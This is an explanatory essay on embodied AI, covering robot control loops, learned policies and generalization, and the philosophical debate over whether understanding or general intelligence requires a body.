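# Embodied AI and the route from narrow products to general-purpose agency

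## What embodied AI is, and three questions about it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine it controls. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse arms and humanoid robots are the usual examples. A chatbot on its own is not embodied, because its output is text that a person has to act on.

Most robots in use today are far from intelligent. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most deployed robots are single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Humanoids are rare but increasing in number, with about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026. Some companies hope that machines like these can progress from doing one job to doing many. Some researchers go further and argue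 that no AI will become generally intelligent without a body, while others think a body mostly adds difficulty. Distinguishing these claims requires a few definitions.

### How a robot turns sensing into movement

A robot's sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and gauges in the joints, turn the state of the world into numbers. Its software uses these to control actuators, mostly electric motors, which produce movement. The software runs in a loop that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call See-Think-Act in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It estimates where the robot is and what surrounds it, selects an action, carries it out, and reads the sensors again, because the movement has changed what they detect. In a real robot, the parts of this loop run at different speeds. In the book's example of a four-rotor drone, the object detector handles about 30 camera frames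 a second, the trajectory planner updates about 10 times a second, and the flight controller corrects the rotors about 200 times a second.

A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes household robots used at the company Physical Intelligence that have 18 or 19: six in each of two arms, one in each of two grippers, three in a wheeled base that slides in two directions and turns, and one or two in a torso lift. The paper's model sends targets for all of them 50 times a second.

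A policy is the program, usually learned, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write it as $\pi(a \mid o^n, l)$. Given $n$ observations $o$ (here, camera images) and an instruction $l$ in words, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action $a$.

There are two main ways to learn a policy. In learning from demonstrations, people perform the task, often by teleoperation (steering the robot from a distance), and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions they took. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, points out that engineers then don't have to define success as a number, and the robot avoids much risky trial and error. The weakness is drift, in which a small slip takes the robot into a situation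 that no demonstrator met, the policy's next action is worse, and the errors compound. A survey, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), describes one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner runs and an expert then labels the right action in the situations it reached.

Reinforcement learning does without the demonstrator. A programmer supplies a reward $r_t$ for each moment $t$, the robot tries things, and training shifts the policy towards whatever raises the expected total

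$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The trials have to happen somewhere, and on real hardware they are slow and break things.

Researchers therefore use simulation, a software copy of the robot and its surroundings that can restart from a saved state. Simulation also allows a scale that no workshop could match. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to design robot arms at random and discard those that would collide with themselves or could not grasp anything. Only about one design in 250 passed, which still left about a million arms. But a simulator never reproduces friction, light or weight exactly, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Varying the simulated appearance and physics during training helps, though how much depends on how well the variation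 covers the real conditions.

### Sorting the hard cases

A welding robot on a car line has sensors and motors, and because the work is too precise to repeat movements without feedback, a controller compares each movement with its target and adjusts it. But the robot has almost nothing to decide. Gammelli and colleagues use it as their example of classical automation, in which engineers design the factory around the robot to prevent surprises. The robot follows a script, so it falls outside embodied AI. The boundary isn't sharp, however. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, places fixed regulators and systems that adapt across changing tasks on one continuum. A welding arm that used a learned model to find seams on unfamiliar parts would be somewhat closer to the adaptive end.

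A robot vacuum that maps rooms and plans a path around the furniture narrowly meets the definition. A robotaxi clearly meets it, because it perceives traffic, chooses manoeuvres and drives through a city with nobody at the wheel.

Smart glasses are harder to classify because they see and hear but cannot move anything. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) count them as embodied because the wearer supplies the body. They work at Meta, which sells such glasses. They also include on-screen avatars but exclude robots that follow a script or are remotely operated. A distinction from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, fits the glasses better. An AI works in a physical environment if it can move things itself, and in a mediated one if a person has to carry out what it proposes. Smart glasses work in a mediated environment.

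The literature disagrees on whether agents in simulated worlds are embodied. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) counts a simulated system as embodied if it is in continuous feedback with its environment. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) requires a real physical carrier. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree. It considers a simulated agent embodied in a formal sense, but notes that the agent's sensors, available actions and policy workings are mostly protected from anything that happens in the simulated world, as a living organism's are not. If embodied AI means acting on the physical world, work in simulation is preparation for it, and the interesting question is how much of that work carries over.

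The remaining case is a language model in a data centre that controls a robot over the internet. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service for this arrangement, in which customers control their own robots with its cloud-hosted models. The robot may be a continent away from the model, but together they sense, act and respond to the result, so the whole system counts as embodied, though the model by itself does not. *Physical AI* makes the same distinction between a component and a complete system. Because embodiment is a property of the whole system, the same language model could be part of an embodied system when it moves a robot arm but not when it answers email.

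### Narrow, general, and the kitchen table

A robot that "can clear a table" may be able to do very little or a great deal. In a test from *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the job is to sort 12 objects into two containers, one for dishes and utensils and one for rubbish, with a single arm that stays in one place. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), it is to put waste in the correct bins and a wallet or sunglasses case in a storage basket, without throwing the belongings away. Success at either would leave open how the robot fares on four separate axes:

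- Tasks: whether it can also wipe the table or load the dishwasher.
- Objects: whether it can cope with a jug it has never handled, or a glass that is still half full.
- Places: whether it works in somebody else's kitchen, under other lights, with the table against a wall.
- Bodies: whether the same model works on a different arm, or on a humanoid.

A narrow system succeeds only within a small range on these axes, and a general one succeeds across a wide range on all of them. Systems can fall anywhere in between. Success beyond the training data on any axis is called transfer. Gao and colleagues use a finer division of 22 axes. They start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate", change one thing at a time, and sort each change by whether it alters the image, the wording or the movement required. New lighting alters only the image, while swapping the carrot for a courgette alters all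 three. This is one reason a robot can appear robust in one demonstration and fail in the next.

Real systems are uneven in this way. The *π0.5* model generalizes fairly well to new places. In three homes absent from its training data, it put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and laundry in a basket. Black and colleagues also trained versions on household data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in unfamiliar mock homes. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control model trained in the test homes. But the tests covered only a handful of chores on two similar robots.

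*OmniAct* is nearly the reverse. It succeeded in 63.0% of simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were missing from its training data, and it completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials on a real arm it had never controlled. It might be able to move a cup with almost any arm, but its tasks come in only six families (picking up, opening, closing and three kinds of placing an object), and its training doesn't cover wiping up a spill.

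Tasks may be the hardest axis. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports early signs of progress on it. The robot was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. It made a few false starts and finished part of the task, and it did much better when a person talked it through step by step. The same model also showed some breadth across hardware. It folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry-folding data, about as successfully as expert human operators on their first attempt with those arms.

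Breadth is also different from independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems for autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo robotaxi 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, 3 on both. The robotaxi needs less supervision but can do fewer kinds of tasks.

Agency involves both qualities. As a working definition, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its actions and correcting them as results come in, and general-purpose agency is the ability to do this for many kinds of goal in unfamiliar settings. (The dispute over whether an agent must also have beliefs, or something of its own at stake, is covered later.) No robot has general-purpose agency yet. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* found no evidence, in the work it surveyed, that robots meet even the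 lower standard of completing long missions unattended across a broad and properly tested domain.

### Necessity, route and separateness

Arguments about embodied AI tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether general intelligence needs a body at all. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards artificial general intelligence, and that large language models can be only one component of it. The meaning of this claim depends on what counts as a body. Their definition covers anything that perceives, influences and learns from its surroundings, including a router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network. If a router qualifies, then a software agent that learns from running code presumably does too, and the claim is no longer specifically about robots. A more substantive claim is that general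 intelligence needs a machine situated among physical things.

Another question is whether a narrow embodied product, such as a robot vacuum, a robotaxi or a laundry-folding machine, can grow into something general. This could happen in quite different ways. The machine might learn more jobs, the data from its work might train a model for other machines, or someone might replace its software with a more general model from elsewhere. In the last case the product becomes general, but its earlier work contributed nothing to the change. A company can switch between these in its sales pitch without anyone noticing.

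The question of separateness is which problems an AI faces only when it has a body. *Physical AI* gives the example of an AI that may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to estimate its mass, detect that it is slipping or adjust the grip in time. Reliability is another such problem. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Some of those mistakes will cause damage that can't be undone.

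Nearly any combination of answers to these questions is possible. Someone may think that general intelligence will arrive as pure software, but that robots running it will still struggle for years with physical tasks such as handling plates. That person answers no on necessity and sees a great deal of separateness. Someone else may think that intelligence does need a body, but that no product now on sale leads to it, because a robot that vacuums for a million hours learns mostly how to vacuum.

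Evidence on one of these questions may not bear on the others. Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, on simulated arms. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for *OmniAct* on the same task families. Since GPT-6 Astra wasn't built for robots, its successes are some evidence against the claim that embodiment is necessary. The gap between the two models may reflect what a body adds, though it narrowed to about ten points when the language model had twice as many steps. Neither result shows whether a narrow product such as a robot vacuum cleaner can develop into a general-purpose household robot.

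The air fryer result is harder to interpret. When Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of the skill, it found two of its own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some footage of a different arm from a public data set. The company thinks the knowledge probably came from a mixture of robot experience and pretraining on images and text from the web. The result supports the route from narrow products to general ones if robot experience supplied most of that knowledge, but if the web did, the robot's generality came largely from data that no robot had to gather.

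## Whether understanding needs a body

The oldest reason for thinking that general intelligence needs a body concerns meaning. A chatbot can write accurately about lemons, but it has never seen, squeezed or tasted one, so (the thought goes) the word "lemon" means nothing to it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. To understand a symbol is to connect it with what it stands for.
2. A system whose symbols lead only to other symbols never makes that connection.
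3. Only perception and action through a body can make it.

If all three premises hold, a system without a body understands nothing. The writers usually cited for this conclusion argued mostly for the first two premises, and they disagree about what would provide the connection, which researchers call grounding.

### From the dictionary to the frisbee

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem and challenged the theory that the mind is a symbol system, in which rules combine arbitrary tokens according to their shapes alone. Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on what they know of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to the next, and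 Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer was in that position. The example builds on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them.

Harnad's solution is to ground words in the senses. A system first forms analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina, which let it tell two horses apart. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and everything else, which lets it name a horse. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, "zebra" can take its meaning from a description, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognize the first one they meet. The zebra example matters more than the dictionary example for what came later, because it allows most words to be grounded second-hand.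 That leaves open how much grounding has to be first-hand, and whether it has to be the system's own. The scheme also relies mostly on eyes and makes little use of hands and legs.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already made a different complaint in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he drew on Heidegger to argue that intelligence rests on practical know-how that nobody can write out as facts and rules. Memorizing a manual on how a bicycle stays upright, for example, doesn't enable someone to ride one. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes this critique as centred on embodied know-how and its absence from disembodied systems. On this view, more text can't supply the missing know-how, because it can't be put into words.

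Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the worry about meaning to language models. They argued that a system which learns only from linguistic form, meaning marks, bytes or sounds, has no way to learn meaning. Bender's lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Neural language models* class define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

that is, a set of pairs, each joining an expression $e$ to a communicative intent $i$. The intent is something outside language that the speaker wants to get across, and to understand is to recover $i$ from $e$ in context. A model that trains on text gets any number of $e$'s and never an $i$.

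In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and studies the patterns for as long as it likes, then cuts B off and answers in B's place. It manages small talk about the sunset well enough. Then A describes a catapult she has made out of coconuts and asks for an opinion, or says that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, a stick or a bear. To illustrate the problem, Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!"

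Bender and Koller give another, perhaps better, example. A model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, but sees only the text of the programs and never their output. It is then asked for the result of running a program. They agree that this test is unfair because the training data lack what it requires, which is their point.

None of this is yet an argument that understanding needs a body. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two objections that people often treat as one. Harnad objects that nothing links the tokens to their referents, and Bender and Koller add that a model has no communicative intentions behind its sentences. The remedy in the slides is data that tie language to reality or interaction. Their evidence from infants concerns joint attention, in which a child and a carer attend to the same thing and both know it. A body is one way to achieve joint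 attention, but the definitions don't require one.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, came closer to requiring a body. They ranked what a language learner can draw on in five widening "World Scopes": a small corpus, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. If a driver chose a compact parking space because "it looked big enough", "it" is the space, but if the reason was that "it looked small enough", "it" is the car. A learner that has only text should have trouble telling which is meant. A learner with endless video would still probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. Only a learner that has handled objects would see all the ways an orange is more like a baseball than a banana, and the ways it isn't. But their embodied learner may act in a maze on a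 screen or in a simulated house, because they asked for action with consequences, which software can take.

### The predictions, and how they fared

One can read the octopus thought experiment as a forecast about performance. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reconstructs it as the claim that some test will eventually expose any learner that has seen only form. That claim is weak because it doesn't specify the test or how long the exposure will take. But Bender and Koller did name one specific task, writing that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

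This was wrong. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series, which got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, though only after careful prompting. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, adds that later researchers taught small networks of the same general type to add whole numbers. Current language models can also answer questions from Bisk and colleagues, such as why a paper plate flies badly. The original questions have been on the web for years, so correct answers to them prove little, but models also answer new ones of the same kind.

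Bender and Koller can reply, as Michael explains, that they meant the scenarios to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to serve as a diagnostic. When a system passes a test, that can also show that the test was weak. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, was supposed to require common sense. Systems scored over 90% on it, yet in other careful tests they still did no better than chance or relied on shallow shortcuts. Michael also warns that anyone who always defends their view this way will never let evidence change it.

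General-purpose agency is a matter of behaviour. If a lack of understanding never affects what a system can do, it can't stop the system from being general, though it may still matter for other reasons.

### How much of the world is in the text

Guerzhoy's comparison of the octopus to early astronomers suggests why text turned out to be enough for arithmetic. The astronomers watched lights move without knowing the mechanism, and worked it out by preferring simpler theories. The way people arrange words also depends on how the world is, and an octopus could start by noticing that certain messages recur with the tides. Guerzhoy admits that astronomers have more freedom than the octopus to choose what to observe, but Kepler worked largely from data that Tycho Brahe had already collected.

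The comparison is imperfect because Kepler could see and knew roughly what a light in the sky was. The octopus might work out a perfect map of the islands and still not know that it was a map of islands. So premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that text doesn't carry the structure of the world. The second is that even if it did, nothing would connect that structure to the things it represents.

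Experiments have weakened the claim about structure more than the others. The cleanest experiment used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used for language on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, without the board, colours or rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

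A network could in principle do that with surface statistics. The researchers therefore used a probe, a small second network trained to predict each square's state from the first network's internal activity. It got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with roughly a quarter when the game network was untrained. They then changed the internal activity so that the probe would classify a disc as flipped, and the game network's predicted moves shifted to match the altered board. This last step matters most because a probe might find information that the network never uses.

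Later studies gave mixed evidence. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe also worked if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks' routes were nearly always valid, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist, and the networks handled detours badly. Networks can therefore learn a good deal of structure from sequences, but good predictions don't guarantee that the structure is right. Othello is also a formal game, so results from it may not extend to physical objects such as lemons.

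For words about the physical world, Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others on colours and directions. A model trained only on text arranges these words internally in nearly the same pattern as a model that has also seen images. In one study, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model could connect this pattern to something outside itself. They drew a small grid in text characters, showed the model what "left" meant there, and checked whether it could work out "right". Small models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, generalised to several words for which it had seen no example.

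This result also bears on how words connect to the things they refer to. It is a small-scale version of Harnad's zebra example, in which grounding a few words makes it possible to ground the rest. Someone still has to ground those first words, and the grid was itself text. But the experiment suggests that a system may need far less first-hand grounding than the dictionary example implies, because it has already learned most of the relations among words before any are grounded.

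### Thinking without senses

Chalmers argues against premise 1, or at least the version of it that ties thinking to the senses. He calls this version the sense-thought thesis, which says that a being can think at time $t$ only if it was able to sense at $t$ or earlier. He counts bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, so the thesis covers the views of many who think that thought depends on the body. A single possible counterexample would refute it, and Chalmers proposes what he calls a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental images.

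We can imagine a machine that does nothing except arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something defeats the conception. He considers whether this one is defeated because all concepts are partly sensory, or because all thought depends on relations to the environment, on external tools, on the body or on movement. The concept *red* plausibly has a sensory part, for example, but the concept *two* plausibly doesn't. In each case he finds that the evidence favours the claim about some thought and gives little support to the claim about all thought.

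Much depends on how far one trusts arguments from what people can imagine. Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive one, and grants that a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never come to think. He is disputing a claim about every possible thinker, so this point about human development doesn't count against him. But a defender of bodies may only be making the point about human development, and the claim that minds have to learn by acting is a separate argument.

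According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causation and itself, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. But it could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or concepts of bodily action such as *dancing*, and its concept of space might be only mathematical. Without a causal link to Barack Obama or to water, it arguably couldn't think about either as such.

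A being that can also read and write gets much of this back. If people tell it enough about Obama, it can think about Obama, as most of us do after reading a newspaper. It learned the name from a community in which some people have met him, and Chalmers thinks this chain is enough to secure reference. That is an answer to the problem of the unlabelled map, and it fits how humans use most names. Anyone today can understand a sentence about Julius Caesar without ever having been near him.

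Sensory words remain the hard case. Chalmers uses the philosophical example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. She can use "red" correctly in conversation, but her grasp of it is incomplete. It is less clear whether the missing part would improve her answers. Chalmers notes that a text-only version of GPT-4 and a version that also took images scored about the same on standardized exams. However, these exams are mostly text, so they are a poor test of what a model gains from seeing.

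### People who lack a sense or a limb

Some people are closer to Mary's situation than any machine is. Trott connects the two debates in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, arguing that if humanlike understanding depends crucially on embodiment, models that learn from text alone can't understand as humans do. So it's worth knowing what happens to people's understanding when they lack part of the usual experience.

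Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, compared sighted adults with adults blind from birth. Blind participants were less likely to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign, but they reasoned about colour and explained it much as sighted people did. For example, they inferred that two bananas or two stop signs probably match, while two cars may well not. They reasoned the same way about invented objects, which nobody had told them about. These results are close to the reverse of what one might expect, which is that blind people would pick up facts such as "bananas are yellow" without much idea of how colour works.

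So a person can acquire a working theory of colour largely through language. This result can't simply be extended to chatbots, because blind people have touch, hearing and a body that moves through a world of objects, and they may well use all of these to make sense of what others tell them about colour. The study is evidence against the idea that every concept needs its own sense, but it doesn't show how much understanding would remain without any senses.

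Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, provide evidence about movement. Many of those with the more severe forms never walk. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease, who did about as well as their healthy siblings and unrelated controls. This evidence is also limited, because these children can see and feel, and can often move their hands a little or have other people move things for them. But it does rule out the idea that ordinary reasoning depends on a normal amount of walking, reaching and grasping.

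### Grounding by other means

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that symbols must be tied to something outside them, but reject the claim that a body has to provide that tie. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things in a reality external to the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They collect five published definitions of intelligence, argue that any agent with four properties would satisfy them all, and then ask what each property requires.

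*Motivation* requires an agent to rank some situations as better than others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the values have to come from outside it. Some theorists tie motivation to staying alive, but Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a hard, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that a digital environment could present an equally hard one.

*Prediction* requires no grounding. Language models use statistics to predict human text well enough to pass for human in conversation.

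To understand causality, an agent has to act, see what changes, and act again in a setting whose rules stay the same. That setting can be a file system or a website.

Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to move towards better ones. The values need grounding, which human ratings of a model's answers can supply. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error show that a system can learn to reach better outcomes without a body.

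To make this concrete, they imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for things to sell, such as code fixes or data processing, compares what each brings in, and shifts its effort to whatever pays. A human helper transfers money and gets the model onto websites that block bots, but may only follow instructions, so that every idea comes from the model.

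The example is good because success is hard to fake. An agent that misunderstood "invoice" in any way that mattered would not get paid. The agent does rely on the helper for physical tasks, and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms it works partly in a mediated environment. More importantly, its customers have bodies, as do the people who run the websites and set the prices, and Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent's reward must have some basis in real-world utility. So the agent seems to depend on people with bodies, even though it doesn't need a body itself.

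Ma and Narayanan's list of properties is also open to dispute, because anyone who thinks a feel for weight and balance is part of intelligence will say the list is incomplete. They answer that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent with no physical environment doesn't need physical intuition. This is consistent, but it makes their conclusion less interesting to anyone who wants one system to both process invoices and handle dishes. They concede that although a machine could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, a body may be the only practical way to get it. They even expect artificial intelligence to come first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. So far, the most general systems in use have instead learned mainly from text, images and code.

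Harnad (2024) maintains his earlier position in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4. He grants that the model's abilities are astonishing but denies that it understands anything. He argues that indirect grounding through words depends on direct grounding through the senses and muscles, which the model lacks. He requires more than conversation as a test, asking for a robot that nobody could tell from a person by what it says or how it acts among physical things.

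He also argues that a robot would differ in kind from a chat program. Searle could run a chat program by hand and report that he understood no Chinese. He couldn't do this with a robot, because sensing and moving aren't computations he could copy onto paper. That seems right, but it shows only that Searle's test doesn't apply to robots, and gives no positive reason to think that a robot understands.

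Harnad's disagreement with Ma and Narayanan rests on his view that understanding a sentence also *feels like something*. He holds that GPT-4 lacks this feeling as well as the grounding. He acknowledges that nobody knows why a robot that could do everything a person does would need to feel anything. If feeling is the criterion, a body isn't enough for understanding, and whether a body is necessary becomes a question about consciousness. Evidence from probes or invoices doesn't bear on that question.

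### What is left of the thesis

There is good evidence that bodies shape *human* concepts. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reviews studies in which brain areas for using tools become active when people hear or read about hammers or pencils. In other studies, people respond more slowly when the movement they must make conflicts with the one a sentence describes. *Language (Re)modelling* (2020) describes the theory that we understand language by partly re-enacting experience, using patterns such as containment and force that we learned from moving about before we could talk. Bisk and colleagues point to everyday metaphors such as "a distant concern".

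This evidence is limited even for humans, because a brain area may be active during understanding without producing it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) ran eight experiments with people born without arms or with very short ones, who had never made the hand movements they watched others make. Despite some variation, these participants perceived, predicted and remembered such actions as efficiently as other people.

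The argument most often goes wrong when it moves from "human concepts are shaped by bodies" to "no understanding without a body." *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), for instance, lists embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, and counts its absence as one of the two current limitations of chatbots. But these achievements all came from embodied creatures because no others have had the chance to produce them. Bakshi (2026) also thinks that general intelligence needs grounding, but acknowledges in *What General Intelligence Requires* that humans are the only example available, so one has to separate what any general intelligence would need from what human intelligence happens to have.

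The view that understanding of any kind needs a body of one's own has little support left. Its defenders have to discount arithmetic, the blind participants' reasoning about colour and the agent that gets paid, which they can do only by defining understanding as something behaviour can't reveal. Some philosophers accept such a definition, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

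The view that symbols need some causal link to the world is much more plausible than the stronger view that understanding needs a body. The link can run through text that other people wrote, tools, or a camera. Harnad already allowed for most of this with his example of a zebra, which someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn to identify from a description. Chalmers would add that thoughts about numbers may not need even a causal link.

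The view that some concepts stay incomplete without the matching experience also survives, and it applies to a text-trained model's grasp of *red*, *painful* and *dancing*. A modest form of Dreyfus's point survives too, since knowing how to grip a glass is different from being able to describe it. The size of that difference in a machine is an empirical question. Chalmers reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what a model learned from text to control a body, with only brief further training. He takes this as a sign that knowing *that* and knowing *how* are closer in such systems than Dreyfus supposed.

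## Whether general intelligence must be learned by acting in the world

Even if a machine can understand things without a body, the only practical way to make it generally intelligent may be to let it act in the world and learn from what happens. In the paper that introduced his imitation game, Alan Turing (1950) asked where to start if machines were to compete with people in all intellectual fields. Many people, he wrote, favoured something very abstract, such as chess. The alternative was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both.

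Turing thought a machine could learn without much of a body. He supposed that his child machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education mainly requires two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

Some recent position papers make much stronger claims. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires embodiment, and that most discerning researchers won't believe a machine has AGI until it has successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. Paolo and colleagues complain that large models stay fixed after training and have no stake in whether their output is true. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop, presents the hypothesis that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence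 but may not be sufficient.

### Every known case has a body

The simplest argument for embodiment is that the only agents people agree are intelligent have bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* uses this argument and adds that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own.

How much can such a sample show? Let $N$ be the claim that general intelligence needs a body, and let $E$ be the observation that every natural case has one. The observation favours $N$ only as far as the ratio

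$$\frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not } N)}$$

is greater than 1. The top is 1. But the bottom is also very close to 1, because natural selection works only on organisms with bodies, so the observation hardly changes the odds. The same sample would "show" that general intelligence needs carbon. In 1945 every chess player had a body too.

The sample does show that having a body, together with the right brain and upbringing, is one way to reach general intelligence. That is a decent reason for some researchers to build robots, but not a reason to expect the other approaches to fail.

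### What evolution spent its time on

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Brooks (1990) makes a better argument, based on how long evolution took to produce each ability. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish only about 550 million years ago. Humans have existed in roughly their present form for 2.5 million years and have been writing for less than 5,000, about a millionth of the history of life. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive.

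The machines of the time seemed to support this. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first connected cameras and arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Twenty years later, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the physical pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

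This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that hundreds of millions of years of selection have made us so good at seeing and moving that we don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it, but until recently we had no competition. To try to measure the gap, he compared the circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work. He estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations a second, and matching a whole brain ten trillion. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

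Brooks turned the evolutionary story into a rule for building machines. Engineers should start with simple behaviours that link sensors directly to motors, then add layers without altering the ones that already work. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he added that every stage should be a complete system operating in the real world, and that at simple levels an internal model of the world gets in the way. His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. The part of Herbert that located cans steered the robot until its arm was in front of one, without sending the arm a message. The arm started to search because the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

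Brooks himself raises the best objection, which is that evolution may have sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case engineers can start from symbols and skip the slow part. He replies that mobile robots which relied on symbols did worse than his own, because nobody had fitted the symbols to the robots' sensors and motors. This is a strong argument about robots, but it doesn't apply to a program that proves theorems, which has no sensors for its symbols to fit. The dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because evolution wasn't directed at reasoning and may have taken so long only because little selected for it. Language models also start from the writing of people who had already evolved, rather than from where bacteria did.

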